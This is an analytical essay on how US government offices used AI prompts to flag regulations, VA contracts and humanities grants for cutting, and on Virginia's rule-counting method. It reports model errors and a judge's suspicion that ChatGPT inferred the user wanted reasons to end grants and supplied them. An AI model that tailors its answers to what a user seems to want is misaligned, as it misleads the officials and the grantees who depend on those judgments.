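The tool's instructions also discourage officials from repairing regulations. Under the order, officials were to draw up an agenda to "rescind or modify" the regulations they identified. In the tool, a substantive rewrite is a "last resort", available if the policy group finds that full or partial elimination is not feasible. Minor revisions are allowed if they follow from a deletion. So if a sensible rule on inspections contains an outdated deadline, the official must first consider deleting the whole rule, and then the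 clause with the deadline, before proposing a better date.

The form collects longer explanations for keeping rules than for deleting them, but the law generally requires a federal agency to explain only deletions. When it repeals a regulation, the agency normally has to give its reasons publicly and answer significant objections. DOGE intended to use reviewers' explanations in drafting the legal notices, so a one-sentence reason for a deletion may be all the drafting software receives from the person who knows the rule best.

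A serious argument supports tilting the form this way. Officials who wrote or administer a rule may defend it out of habit, and Natanson and colleagues report that agency employees had often rebuffed DOGE's attempts to take a larger role in deregulation. If an administration thinks an agency keeps too many rules, it can reasonably put the burden of proof on those who want to keep them. But doing so assumes that keeping a bad rule is worse than losing a good one, and people who accept all the facts can reject that judgment. Any account of what the tool was built to do should include this judgment along with the criteria.

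The later version of the guide is slightly better than the one Langmack circulated in May. It asks staff to explain the difference when they agree with a recommendation but for different reasons, which could expose bad reasoning behind an acceptable result. The default and the unequal demands for reasons stayed the same.

### How far the president's authority reaches

DOGE's defenders can cite a published order from an elected president. The order's openly stated aims include "the deconstruction of the overbearing and burdensome administrative state". James Burnham, DOGE's former chief attorney, told the Washington Post that using AI creatively was a logical way to advance the president's agenda in the time available. The Post also reported that a DOGE presentation listed four lawyers, including Burnham, as having vetted and endorsed the tool.

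HUD's staff also made the final decision on each row. The slides repeat that "Agency Policy and Legal Teams Make All The Decisions", and the guide gives staff several ways to reject a recommendation. A HUD spokesperson told the Post that the developments were meant to add to staff's judgment and expertise, not replace them.

The spreadsheet could not repeal anything either. In its briefing *Can DOGE Use AI for Deregulation?* (2025), the Conference Board, a business research group, explains that an agency usually has to give notice of a repeal, take comments and respond to the significant ones. The group judged that purely internal uses of AI, such as picking out rules to consider, were the most likely to survive in court. It saw more risk in using AI to analyse comments or write the repeals, because an agency might have to explain to a judge how its software identified the significant comments.

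These points answer the charge that software was deleting housing rules on its own, but they are less helpful in showing who authorized the policy choices behind the list. The president's order covers seven classes. Four choices that did not come from the order probably did most to lengthen the list: the "statutorily required" column, the default, the unequal demands for reasons and the reluctance to rewrite. The instructions name no official who approved any of them. HUD's secretary could have adopted them openly, so that anyone who objected would know who was responsible.

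Staff decide each row, as promised, but they did not choose the question or the default, and how carefully they could decide depended on the time they had. In its presentation, DOGE estimated that removing 100,000 regulations would take 3.6 million hours under the existing system, or 36 hours each, and promised to save 93% of that labour. That would leave about two and a half hours per regulation for everything people still had to do, from checking the recommendation to settling the final rule.

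### Targets, errors and repeals

The presentation, dated 1 July 2025, set out a plan for the whole federal government. It classified some 200,000 regulations as 50% not required by law, 38% required by law, and 12% "Not Required but Agency Needs". It claimed that deleting the first group, about 100,000 rules, would recover $3.3 trillion a year. The Post could not establish how DOGE had calculated these figures. Agencies were to finish their lists by 1 September, after which DOGE would compile what the presentation called a "delete list of 50%", according to Engadget's *DOGE is reportedly pushing an AI tool* (2025). The whole process was to end by 20 January 2026.

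The 12% is the most revealing number. Agency staff were supposed to use the spreadsheet to decide whether their agency needed each rule that no statute requires. Two months before the lists were due, DOGE had already put a figure on their answers, with agencies needing about one in five of the 62% of rules that the law does not require. This may have been harmless as a forecast, but as a target it comes close to what Elizabeth Anderson objected to, an inquiry that values drive to a predetermined conclusion.

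Agencies were under pressure to treat such figures as targets. An earlier executive order required them to repeal ten rules for every new one, and DOGE promised in its slides that the tool would let each agency "easily meet" that ratio. White House staff tracked how quickly agencies were cutting rules. One person familiar with the effort told the Post that the White House wanted their agency higher on the "leader board".

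In the presentation, DOGE claimed "decisions on 1,083 regulatory sections" at HUD in under two weeks, or more than 100 per working day. Three HUD employees confirmed that an AI tool had recently reviewed hundreds of lines of regulations there, perhaps more than 1,000. HUD's spokesperson said the department had made no final decisions about using AI to cut regulations. DOGE's claim and the spokesperson's statement can both be true if DOGE counted spreadsheet entries as decisions.

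One HUD employee who took part said the tool had flagged regulatory language in a couple of places as going beyond the statute, when in fact "the AI read the language wrong". This is a single anonymous account and gives no error rate, so it cannot show whether the tool was less accurate than a hurried lawyer. The employee caught those mistakes, but by default the sections would have stayed on the list for deletion.

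It remains unclear whether HUD has repealed any housing rule because of SweetREX. In May 2026, a source familiar with the records told FedScoop that neither the documents nor the Federal Register, where agencies publish their rule changes, would show whether it had. HUD did not answer FedScoop's questions about whether it had deployed the tool, and the department's public inventory of AI uses does not list it. The effort may have moved elsewhere. By mid-2026, Langmack's LinkedIn profile listed him as executive director of deregulation AI at the Office of Management and Budget, the part of the White House that reviews federal rules. Tracing a repeal to the tool would require the completed spreadsheets, with the reviewers' answers.

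### What to look for in an instruction document

- The question that the tool answers, set beside the question that the person in authority asked. Compare them word by word, including "and" and "or".
- Words such as "may", "appears" and "potentially", which lower the amount of evidence needed to flag a case.
- Any criterion on which the tool receives no information.
- What happens to a case if the reviewer does nothing, and which answer ends the review.
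- The amount of writing that each answer requires, and whether one answer commits the reviewer to two different claims.
- Options that are missing or hard to reach, especially correcting a case instead of deleting it.
- A number of deletions that someone fixed, or predicted, before the review began.
- Whether the document is the prompt itself or a summary of it, and whether other versions exist.

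## Finding words the model was left to define: cancelled contracts and grants

HUD released only a summary of its criteria, but the prompts for two other DOGE projects from the spring of 2025 are public. The person who wrote one posted it online, and the other came out in a lawsuit. Each prompt relies on a term that it leaves largely undefined. The term is "direct patient care" in a tool for cancelling veterans' health contracts, and "DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion) in a search for grants to end.

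The model gives such an expression a meaning that no official chose, as it does with "modern permitting practice" in the invented permit office. That meaning may also vary from case to case, because both projects gave the model one contract or grant at a time and nothing required it to interpret the word consistently.

Legislators also leave words like "reasonable" and "undue" undefined, but they normally leave the interpretation to someone in particular, such as an agency that has to defend its reading and a court that can correct it. When the author of a prompt leaves a word for software to interpret, nobody has to write the interpretation down, so the people affected have no stated reading to challenge.

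### "Munchable" contracts at Veterans Affairs

The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) runs 170 hospitals and nearly 1,200 clinics, which rely on contractors for many services. In February 2025, an executive order gave federal agencies 30 days to review their contracts and grants. The VA said it had 76,000 contracts. Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer who had founded a small e-commerce company, started at DOGE on 17 March and wrote the first version of a review tool the next day, using AI to write some of the code. ProPublica, the investigative newsroom that obtained the code and the list of flagged contracts, reported that he had no experience in health care or government.

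The tool labelled contracts "MUNCHABLE" or not. That label describes what DOGE might do to a contract rather than the contract itself, so a reader cannot tell whether the model found waste, duplication or a service that someone considered a low priority.

For each contract, a model read only the first 10,000 characters, or about 2,500 words. It first extracted details such as the contract's number and value, then assigned a level based on how far the service was from patient care. *How ProPublica Exposed a Flawed AI Tool 'Munching' Hundreds of Veteran Contracts*, an article from GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, describes these levels. "Direct patient care", such as bedside nursing, was level 0 and not munchable. Level 1 included consultants whose work VA staff could not take over. Contracts "multiple layers removed from veterans care" were candidates for cutting, as were DEI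 programmes.

ProPublica reviewed the instructions with outside experts in *Inside the AI Prompts DOGE Used to “Munch” Contracts*. The prompt is long, but many of its definitions depend on words it doesn't define. It gives the most detail on "direct patient care", yet the model still had to decide what counted as "critical" medical equipment or "proven efficacy". It gives specific examples of "soft services", then adds catch-alls such as "non-performing/non-essential contracts". It also lists tasks that VA staff could supposedly take over easily, and the model flagged more than 500 contracts for that reason.

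The model flagged several contracts for internet service at VA offices. In one case, its stated rationale was that connectivity was "multiple layers removed from direct clinical patient care" and that staff could probably provide it themselves. The prompt exempted "healthcare IT infrastructure directly supporting patient care" but did not specify whether that included internet connections.

Another flagged contract covered maintenance of ceiling lifts, the hoists that staff use to move patients. The model found no information about it and entered "not found" in every field, but still flagged the contract, "assuming the contract is for administrative or related support services". The contract described the lifts as critical safety devices for employees and patients. The model thus treated a lack of evidence as a reason to flag a contract, although none of the prompt instructions that ProPublica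 discussed told it to.

One part of the prompt lists clarifications that DOGE staff added after reviewing earlier results. ProPublica found that the only clarifications about past errors concerned contracts the model had failed to flag. Lavingia thought they probably came from a session where a colleague complained that the tool was "not being aggressive enough". An early version may well have missed contracts that DOGE had good reason to cut, but a team that corrects only omissions makes "munchable" a little broader each time without having to decide how broad it should be. A reviewer can detect this by sorting a prompt's corrections and examples by whether each one makes the model flag more items or fewer.

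The tool flagged more than 2,000 contracts. VA officials said they had cancelled nearly 600 overall, and ProPublica confirmed that these included at least two dozen the tool had flagged. One of those was for maintaining a gene-sequencing device used to develop cancer treatments, and another was for tools to measure and improve nursing care. The number of cancellations that resulted from the tool is unknown, because the total may include contracts that officials cancelled for unrelated reasons, and DOGE had begun picking out VA contracts before Lavingia arrived.

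Lavingia did not defend the list as accurate. "I would never recommend someone run my code and do what it says," he told ProPublica. He said that the deadline was too short for a manual review, that he had to use an older model because the VA already had a contract for it, and that no contract ended without human review. He was also unusually open about the code. He writes in his online diary that he asked Elon Musk for permission to publish it and got it. Some contractors who read the code then wrote to him to learn how to protect their contracts or why they had lost them, a chance that few people harmed by a government list get.

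The department's press secretary, Pete Kasperowicz, called the review a "commonsense precedent". He said that VA contracting experts and senior staff examined each contract several times before any cancellation, and that the VA would not cancel services to veterans without a contingency plan. Staff described a less careful process. Some told ProPublica that they could not see who made the final decisions. Before Lavingia's analysis, staff learned from an internal email that they had 255 characters to explain why a contract was essential.

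### What a better model would leave in place

Several of the tool's failures were plain errors. The model valued about 1,100 contracts at $34 million each, though some were worth as little as $35,000 and the correct figures were in a public database. The limit of 10,000 characters was also avoidable, since other OpenAI models could already accept more than 50 times as much text. Waldo Jaquith, who once oversaw technology contracting at the Treasury, told ProPublica that AI was "absolutely the wrong tool" for the job. His verdict fits an outdated model that read only the opening pages, but it is much less convincing for a current model given the whole contract, comparable prices and a list of services that the law requires.

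A more accurate model would probably have identified what the ceiling lifts were for. But the model identified the internet service correctly and still flagged those contracts, because the prompt ranked services by their distance from the bedside. A hospital's network, payroll and audits all rank low, even though nurses cannot work for long without them. An official could defend the ranking as a rough way to protect care while cutting overheads. It is still a policy judgment, and a more accurate model would apply it more thoroughly.

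The prompt's preference for in-house work is also a policy judgment. Cary Coglianese, a law professor who studies government use of AI, saw in the prompt an assumption that contracts are almost inherently wasteful. He argued that outside firms do some of the listed tasks more cheaply, and that bringing those tasks in-house could draw staff away from patients. Lavingia partly agreed. He said DOGE did not want cuts that would force the VA to hire, because hiring was frozen. Trump officials also aimed to cut about 80,000 of the department's nearly 500,000 staff.

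This second stance had some official backing. Kasperowicz said that the VA would typically end contracts for services it "has the ability to perform itself". "Ability" could mean that staff have the skills, or that they also have the time. Under a hiring freeze, the two readings could lead to opposite decisions on hundreds of contracts. The department had chosen the principle, but an engineer in his first days on the job wrote the list of tasks and left the model to define the rest.

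The VA prompt also told the model to flag DEI contracts but did not define DEI. The model flagged very few contracts for that reason, and procurement experts thought that the opening pages of a contract would rarely contain such information. An undefined term can therefore do little harm in one tool, but leaving DEI undefined did a great deal of harm in the case of the humanities grants.

### "Relate at all": the humanities grants

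The National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) is a federal agency that funds scholarship, museums, archives and teaching. In early April 2025, the government ended more than 1,400 of its grants, worth over $100 million. Judge Colleen McMahon describes how it did so in *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities* (2026), drawing on emails, spreadsheets and sworn testimony.

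President Trump had ordered agencies in January to end DEI grants as far as the law allowed. NEH staff first rated grants awarded since January 2021 as having a high, medium, low or no connection with DEI and related subjects. In March, two DOGE employees, Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh, took over the search. Fox ran a list of "Detection Codes" through the grant descriptions, including "gay", "tribal", "immigrants" and "melting pot". The Authors Guild (2026), one of the groups that sued, pointed out that the list had no counterparts such as "white" or "heterosexual".

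Fox then used ChatGPT to look for further grants among those that NEH staff had not connected with DEI. According to the American Historical Association, another plaintiff, he submitted 1,162 descriptions. His prompt began, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" He instructed ChatGPT to "respond factually", start with a yes or a no, and give an explanation in under 120 characters. Fox did not define DEI and testified that he was unsure how ChatGPT interpreted it. He and Cavanaugh did not read the grant applications, and ChatGPT was given only the short descriptions in a spreadsheet.

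Even with a good definition of DEI, the words "relate at all" would have produced a long list. "At all" removes any minimum, so a passing connection counts as much as a central one. "Relate to" covers any attitude to a subject, so a book attacking diversity programmes qualifies as clearly as one promoting them. One of the president's orders required agencies to identify grantees who had received money "to provide or advance" DEI programmes, services or activities, which is a much narrower criterion. The instruction to respond "factually" did not make Fox's question a factual one, and the 120-character limit left no room for the model to explain how it interpreted DEI.

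Some of the results were wrong on any sensible definition:

- ChatGPT connected DEI with the restoration of Albany's oldest surviving building from the Dutch colonial period, because the work would celebrate the area's historic architecture and culture.
- A whaling museum wanted to build an "inclusive" exhibit around a whale skeleton. ChatGPT answered yes, apparently because of that one word.
- A history of how the plastics industry influenced city building codes also got a yes, with an explanation that merely summarized the project and added "#DEI".

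McMahon suspected that ChatGPT had inferred from the repeated requests that Fox wanted reasons to end grants, and had supplied them. This is plausible, but nobody tested it by asking a neutral question about the same descriptions. ChatGPT did answer no for some grants, including one for a programme in which veterans and others in West Texas would discuss the literature of war. It answered yes for a series of discussions about Chinese American veterans, because the series would "uplift and recognize" their contributions. McMahon found hundreds of explanations in which the only basis for the answer was that a project concerned a particular race, gender or other protected trait. The answers therefore showed a pattern in which ChatGPT often treated work about a minority as DEI, although nobody had written down that definition.

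Fox accepted that definition when lawyers questioned him. ChatGPT had flagged a documentary about the Colfax Massacre, an attack on Black people during Reconstruction, the period after the American Civil War. Fox agreed with the result because the film was "focused on a singular race". NEH's acting chairman, Michael McDonald, disagreed. When he discussed the flagged grants, he asked whether the money would advance a social or political point of view that he associated with DEI. The two men could have agreed on every fact about the film and still disagreed about the label, because they had different ideas of what the government should stop funding.

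McDonald had not known that Fox was using ChatGPT. On 1 April he asked DOGE to spare projects whose stated rationale showed no DEI component, but added that "it's your decision". Fox and Cavanaugh refused. DOGE wrote and sent the termination letters under McDonald's name. One version said that NEH was redirecting its funds "in furtherance of the President's agenda". It mentioned neither DEI nor ChatGPT, so recipients had no way to object that their projects, such as those involving a Dutch house or a whale, had been misjudged.

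### The criterion behind the label

Correcting the ChatGPT results would not have saved most of these grants. DOGE's cancellation lists included about 1,477 grants, and only about 40 awards from the Biden years survived. McMahon counted 1,057 grants that DOGE had marked as DEI, so roughly 400 grants on the lists did not have that label.

Cavanaugh had sent McDonald a spreadsheet titled "Biden Grants" on the day they met. McDonald testified that the aim was to start with "a clean slate" as far as possible. In practice, a grant from the previous administration was likely to end unless someone found a reason to keep it. The archival projects that survived included the papers of George Washington and Thomas Jefferson. When lawyers asked, McDonald could not explain why certain other grants had survived.

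The obvious errors are therefore the least important part of this case. With a careful definition and a better model, the whaling museum's grant would not have been labeled DEI, but the museum might still have lost it. Two stances would have remained: that NEH should stop paying for work about minorities and women, and that a grant awarded under Biden was suspect for that reason alone. Someone who checked only the accuracy of ChatGPT's answers would have missed the second stance entirely.

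### The ruling of 7 May 2026

McMahon ruled for the grant recipients and the scholarly groups on three grounds.

DOGE had no legal authority to end the grants. Congress gave the power to award them to NEH's chair, who must seek a council's advice, and gave DOGE no role. The government replied that McDonald had made the final decision. McMahon found that McDonald's own emails and the rejection of his request showed otherwise.

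McMahon also held that the terminations violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech, because officials had withdrawn grants over the views they saw in them and the grants' association with the previous president. The government argued that it need not pay for every kind of expression. McMahon agreed that Congress may limit what a programme funds, but found that Congress had set no such limit here. The law that created NEH directs it to support work reflecting "the diversity and richness of our American cultural heritage".

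Finally, the terminations denied equal protection, because DOGE had used race, religion, sex and other protected traits to choose grants. The government disputed this and said it had reasonable aims, including rewarding merit, cutting waste and carrying out the goals of an elected administration. McMahon accepted that such aims may be legitimate but found no evidence that DOGE had compared the merit of any grants. She reasoned that a project about Black history is not wasteful just because it concerns Black people.

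McMahon read the government's brief as also suggesting that any viewpoint discrimination was ChatGPT's doing. She firmly rejected this because DOGE had chosen the tool, written the question and adopted the answers, which made the classifications the government's own. This may be the most useful part of the decision for anyone examining a tool, since it means that officials who leave a word undefined are still responsible for the meaning the software gives it.

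The decision is less useful as a rule about prompts. McMahon did not hold that agencies must define their terms, and she said it made no difference whether a grant actually concerned DEI. A precise definition might have made the discrimination easier to prove. Much of her reasoning also depends on NEH grants paying for private speech, so a company that lost a contract to maintain ceiling lifts would need a different argument.

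She ordered the government to withdraw the termination notices but did not order it to pay the money at once. The Authors Guild explained that recipients might have to sue for payment in the Court of Federal Claims, which handles money claims against the government. By 30 June, NEH had begun to restore the grants, according to the Free Speech Center's encyclopedia entry *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities*, which mentions no government appeal. The scholarly associations had appealed in August 2025 against an earlier ruling that they could not challenge cuts to NEH's programmes and staff.

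In November 2026, the Supreme Court declined to hear a case from the wider dispute, over the cancellation of grants to University of California researchers that two agencies considered at odds with the president's DEI policies (CBS News, *Supreme Court rejects case on Trump's bid to cut research grants*). The refusal does not decide which side is right.

### A procedure for disputed words

An examiner can find most of these problems with the prompt, a sample of the results and an afternoon.

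1. **List the evaluative words.** Include the label on the output ("munchable"), words of degree ("at all", "directly", "easily") and any such words inside the definitions. Then count how often each one appears in the model's stated reasons. At the VA, this would have put "direct patient care" at the top and DEI near the bottom.
2. **Write two rival definitions of each important word.** Both should be definitions that some competent person would defend. Then look for a real case on which they disagree. If a thorough search finds none, the word probably matters little. If it finds some, the office can rerun the tool under both definitions to see how much of the list changes.
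3. **Ask who has authority to choose between them.** Start with the statute, then any order that set off the review, then whoever received the power to carry it out. Give that person both definitions and the disputed case, and keep a record of the answer.

The table applies the procedure to the two cases. The definitions of "direct patient care" and "can be done in-house" are illustrations, while those of DEI come from the testimony of Fox and McDonald.

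| Expression | One definition | A rival definition | Where they disagree | Who could choose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct patient care | Treatment by clinical staff | Any service whose loss would soon endanger patients | Ceiling-lift maintenance | The VA secretary, within the law |
| Can be done in-house | VA staff have the skills | VA staff have the skills and the time | Skilled work during a hiring freeze | The VA secretary, within the law |
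| Relates to DEI | Focuses on a particular race, ethnicity or gender | Advances a political or social view associated with DEI | The Colfax Massacre film | Nobody, as a reason to end these grants |

The last cell follows from McMahon's ruling. Fox's definition sorts grants by race and sex, and McDonald's sorts them by viewpoint, so neither could justify the terminations, no matter who adopted it. If someone had shown both definitions to a lawyer in March 2025, the lawyer might have caught the problem before the letters went out.

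## Checking how burden is counted: Virginia's regulatory reduction

Virginia officials defined "burden" far more carefully than DOGE defined its own contested term. Between 2022 and January 2026, the state sought to reduce the burden of its regulations, and it published a guide to counting that burden, including how much each item in a list counts. The policy judgments are in these counting rules, because each rule treats some duties as equal to others.

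On his first day in office, Governor Glenn Youngkin called for a 25% cut in regulatory requirements. The legislature had already ordered two agencies in 2018 to make a cut of that size and the rest to count their requirements. Youngkin created an Office of Regulatory Management with a staff of four, and Reeve Bull, who later became its director, wrote the guide. According to the office's *End of Administration Report* (2026), agencies reduced their requirements from 335,511 to 215,727, or by 35.7%.

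Virginia introduced AI only in July 2025, after agencies had passed the 25% mark. But a tool that searches for burdensome rules also needs some measure of burden, and officials with a target will probably judge the tool by how much it adds to their total.

### What earns a credit

The basic unit is a provision that requires or forbids an action, usually with "shall" or "must". Staff have to look at legal effect, so a "should" counts if people must obey it. Bull and McLaughlin (2025) give two examples in *The Virginia Model*: a rule that a licensee must pass an examination, pay a fee and provide character references counts as three requirements, while a rule that lets her choose between an examination and proof of five years' practice counts as one.

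Only discretionary requirements count towards the target, and the guide defines "discretionary" broadly. If a statute requires continuing education for doctors but doesn't specify the number of hours, the hours requirement is discretionary. Agencies get no credit for dropping requirements that apply only to themselves, since they need little encouragement to do that.

Agencies can also earn partial credit. The Board for Barbers and Cosmetology cut the training required for cosmetologists from 1,500 hours to 1,000. The requirement to train remained, so the office multiplied the number of requirements associated with it by 0.33. For example, 30 requirements would earn the board about 10 credits. This is more sensible than a plain count, which would have given the board no credit for the cut. But the credit is the same whether the hours removed were spent on repetition or on learning how to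 avoid burning a customer's scalp.

| Counting rule | A change that earns credit | What the rule treats as equal |
|---|---|---|
| One requirement per duty | Striking a duty | A duty to pay a small fee and a duty to build a fire exit |
| Partial credit by quantity | Fewer training hours | Every hour of training |
| Partial credit by cost | A cheaper house | Every dollar saved, whatever the dollar used to buy |
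| Requirements in outside documents that a regulation makes binding | Ending the reference to the document | Duties that everyone obeyed and duties that nobody enforced |
| Guidance measured in words, with its own 25% target | Deleting guidance | Instructions for an abolished form and an explanation of how to apply for help |

### The price of a house

The Department of Housing and Community Development had 161,262 requirements, nearly half the state's total. Its own review, which the office published as an appendix, classified 98.5% of them as critical to public health, safety and welfare. The guide protects such requirements from elimination, so the department could cut at most 2,477, or 1.5%. The 25% target did not change, and the department switched from counting requirements to measuring cost, which the guide also allows.

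It took a typical new house and priced Virginia's amendments to the International Residential Code, a model code that many states adopt. The house cost $24,102 less to build under Virginia's version. The department then divided this by $93,870, which the National Association of Home Builders had estimated in 2021 as the amount that regulation of every kind adds to the price of a new home:

$24,102 ÷ $93,870 = 25.7%

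The office's final table gives the department a slightly higher figure, 29.9%, as do Bull and McLaughlin. At that percentage, the department received 48,237 credits, about 6,800 more than it would have at 25.7%. Neither document explains the difference.

The choice of baseline matters more. The department compared Virginia's code with the unamended model code, not with Virginia's earlier requirements. The largest item in the $24,102 is $9,387 for not requiring fire sprinklers in houses and townhouses. But at a code meeting in August 2019, a spokesman for home builders opposed a sprinkler mandate, arguing that anyone who wanted sprinklers could already install them (Virginia DHCD, 2019). The Daily Dispatch reported that the state's housing board then voted 10 to 4 against requiring them. The $3,528 for wall insulation may also be an old saving, because a trade group's *Report to Members on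 the New 2018 Virginia Building Codes* describes the state as keeping its 2009 standard for wood-framed walls. The board does have to decide these questions again with each new edition, and refusing a costly rule keeps future houses cheaper, but someone who bought a house in 2024 did not save $9,387 compared with someone who bought in 2021.

The percentage also depends on what the saving is divided by. According to the Royal Examiner's *Youngkin Turns to AI to Cut More Red Tape Across Virginia Government*, Youngkin described the saving as nearly 6% of the cost of building a home. With a 6% multiplier, the department would have earned about 9,700 credits and the state's total reduction would have been 24.2%, just short of the target.

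The office then applied the multiplier to everything the department regulates, including 39,962 requirements in the fire prevention code and 8,658 for amusement rides. The official burden of the amusement ride rules therefore fell by 30% because stairs in family houses had become cheaper.

Some of the $24,102 comes from loosening rules that people could reasonably want to keep. Virginia allows steeper stairs than the model code, with narrower treads and steps up to 8¼ inches high instead of 7¾, which saves $6,000. It also allows thinner insulation and leakier walls. The office calls the model code's stricter requirements "gold plating" that adds cost without a meaningful gain in safety. But the department priced only construction and left out any savings over the life of the house, so a thinly insulated wall counts as a gain even if the owner spends more on heating every winter. The department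 was more cautious in choosing which amendments to price, including every one that raised costs but only the larger ones that lowered them.

Multiplying the same $24,102 by 30,000 new houses a year gives $723 million, about half of the $1.4 billion a year that the office says the whole programme saves.

### Where the 35.7% comes from

The Department of Transportation earned nearly as many credits as the housing department, but in a different way. Its regulations had made thousands of pages of outside technical documents binding without specifying which parts applied. It ended those references and, according to the Virginia Office of Regulatory Management's *ORM Highlights Late January 2025* (2025), cut more than 9,000 requirements in one week. Each company's permit now specifies the relevant duties. Bull and McLaughlin acknowledge that companies must still comply with most of the same requirements.

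They argue, probably rightly, that a short, tailored list is far more useful to a small business than thousands of pages of dense text. But the list saves reading time, and the credits make that look like a release from duties. The office had blocked a similar move by counting binding requirements in guidance documents, so that agencies couldn't earn credit by shifting text there, but it evidently doesn't count conditions in permits.

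| | Requirements at the start | Credits | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Housing | 161,262 | 48,237 | 29.9% |
| Transport | 73,618 | 43,773 | 59.5% |
| All other agencies | 100,631 | 27,774 | 27.6% |
| Total | 335,511 | 119,784 | 35.7% |

Housing and transport account for about 77% of the credits. The other agencies together still beat the target with a 27.6% reduction, so the programme did more than change how requirements were counted. But some of their reduction also came from reorganising rules. The wildlife department, for example, merged its hunting rules for bear, deer, elk and turkey, which removed dozens of requirements but left hunters' duties mostly unchanged.

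The target does not seem to have forced deep cuts on agencies that resisted them. The Department of Health reduced its requirements by 0.8% and the Department of Health Professions by 4.4%.

### Bull's case for the method

Virginia law already told agencies to review every regulation every four years. According to the Virginia Office of Regulatory Management, they either skipped the reviews or were "rubber-stamping" the rules as still necessary without any real analysis. Bull argues from this failure that agencies will reconsider very few of their rules if they can choose whether to do so, and he thinks federal reviews have failed for the same reason. Bull and McLaughlin compare regulators to dentists, whose training makes them good at finding cavities but also inclined to treat too many. A numerical target makes agencies reexamine the rules they already have.

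Bull prefers counting duties to counting pages or whole regulations, since one regulation may contain hundreds of duties, but he does not present the count as a perfect measure of burden. Partial credit rewards agencies for making a duty lighter when they cannot drop it, and a central office can settle unusual cases consistently.

He also stresses that Virginia estimates benefits. Every new or amended regulation and guidance document needs a cost-benefit analysis, usually of no more than ten pages. Agencies must identify the problem and compare at least three options: the one they prefer, no change, and a stricter or weaker alternative. They must consider the effects on small businesses, families and local governments. They don't have to choose the option with the largest net benefit, but they must explain their choice. Agencies have produced more than a thousand of these analyses, while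 only about 2% of federal rules get a full analysis. Because the analyses are short, the public can argue with them. Bull and McLaughlin write that most people can guess that longer training makes haircuts more expensive, but their view may depend on whether the price rises by 5% or 50%.

The two also argue that rules do harm in combination, even when each one is defensible. They cite a study that found accumulated federal regulation slowed American growth by 0.8 percentage points a year, and another that credited British Columbia's cut of about 40% in regulation with raising its growth by more than one percentage point. Other research they cite links regulation to higher prices, especially for the poor, and suggests that people who must follow too many rules give less attention to the important ones. If this is right, reviewing rules one at a time will miss much of the harm, and a target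 for the total makes sense.

This is a good argument for forcing agencies to review old rules, but a less convincing defence of the credits. Benefits can influence which requirements an agency cuts, but not how much credit it gets, so cutting a useless requirement earns the same as cutting a fairly useful one. An agency that tightens a cheap rule and prevents many injuries gets no credit and may raise its total.

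### Counting words

Some of the research that Bull and McLaughlin cite uses RegData, a database that Patrick McLaughlin helped create. Its software counts words and phrases such as "shall", "must", "may not" and "prohibited" in federal and state regulations. It counts the same way for every code and every year, and no official has to judge what a rule is worth. By this measure, Idaho has cut its regulations by more than half.

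Critics usually object that such counts ignore what the words require. A "must" that closes a factory counts the same as one that sets the size of type on a form. Some of the best evidence for this criticism comes from Virginia's own programme. Its Board of Nursing proposed a new licence for midwives with lighter conditions than the existing ones, which gave midwives an easier way to practise but added several "musts" to the code. A word count would have recorded the midwives' new option as a burden, the merged hunting rules as a large relief and the 500 hours of cosmetology training as no change.

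Mistakes like these may partly cancel out when economists compare thousands of rules over decades, but they are less likely to once officials have a target, because staff can then look for the edits that reduce the count most. A plain word count also includes duties on the government. If a regulation orders an agency to answer applicants within 30 days, deleting the deadline lowers the count and leaves applicants waiting. Virginia avoided this problem by counting only duties on outsiders.

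A falling count also does not establish that people are better off. Bull and McLaughlin report that states that cut their counts have grown faster than the others. They believe deregulation helped but say that finding out how much will take more careful study.

### What the AI pilot added

Youngkin launched the pilot with an executive order on 11 July 2025, when agencies had already reached 26.8%, according to the Office of the Governor of Virginia's *Governor Glenn Youngkin Issues Executive Order 51* (2025). The Royal Examiner reported that a spokesman confirmed AI had played no role in the first 25%. AI may not have played a large role afterwards either. In July 2025, Bull and McLaughlin expected the total to reach about 33% by the end of Youngkin's term, and the office's final report gives no figure for the tool's contribution to the 35.7%.

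Bull's *AI-Empowered Regulatory Reform* describes four main uses of the tool, with officials reviewing the results each time. All four mainly serve to find rules that demand too much. An examiner can learn a good deal about each use by asking what would make the tool flag a rule as too weak.

**Sorting requirements.** The AI compares each requirement with the statute the regulation cites and classifies it as mandatory or discretionary. It can also flag contradictions, such as a $200 fee where the statute allows $100. The same comparison could catch some rules that are too weak, such as one that requires one inspection a year where the statute requires two. It would not catch cases where the agency never wrote a required rule. To find those, the tool would have to start from the statutes, list every duty the legislature gave the agency, and look for a regulation that carries out each one.

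The accuracy of the sorting depends on the citations, which the Virginia Office of Regulatory Management found were often incomplete and almost never mentioned federal requirements. A rule that federal law requires could therefore look discretionary. This mistake is less dangerous in Virginia, where it only marked a rule for officials to consider, than it would be at HUD, where a similar finding led to a recommendation to delete.

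**Estimating costs and benefits.** The tool produces a "very preliminary" estimate in about 20 seconds. A more thorough estimate, which includes a web search for studies, takes 15 to 20 minutes. When the AI finds no source, it makes an educated guess and discloses this. Bull says it did this reliably once told to.

Disclosure allows a reviewer to discount the guesses, but estimating benefits may require more of them than estimating costs. Anyone can look up what fees and training hours cost, while an accident that a rule prevented leaves no record. Someone also has to decide what a prevented death is worth. Virginia's manual encourages agencies to consult the office about that number, and Bull does not mention which one the AI uses. He also reports no comparison between the quick estimates and slower ones. The state could make one at little expense by running the tool on a sample of rules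 that agencies have already analyzed and checking whether it misses benefits more often than costs.

To judge that a rule is too weak, the AI would need to estimate the effects of a hypothetical stricter version. Under Virginia's manual, agencies are supposed to compare alternatives when they write new rules, but Bull doesn't describe the tool as doing this for existing rules.

**Mapping the results.** The estimates feed a "heat map" of rules with high costs, low benefits or both, which officials can use to choose which rules to examine. A rule that is too weak will often have low benefits, so it could well appear on the map. Suppose nurseries have to test their smoke alarms once every five years, which costs almost nothing but also prevents almost no harm. An official could not learn from the map whether to abolish the test or require it every month, and an official with a reduction target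 has a reason to abolish it. Estimating the costs and benefits of a monthly test would help the official decide.

**Comparing states.** The AI also looks for similar rules in neighbouring states and in others that Bull calls "forward-thinking". If Wyoming requires half as many training hours for a profession, with no evidence of poor results, he thinks Virginia should ask whether its own requirement is too high. That is a fair question, and differences between states are among the better sources of evidence on what rules achieve. But there may be no evidence of poor results because nobody in Wyoming has collected any. If every state follows the most lenient one unless there is evidence of harm, standards will keep falling until somebody collects that evidence.

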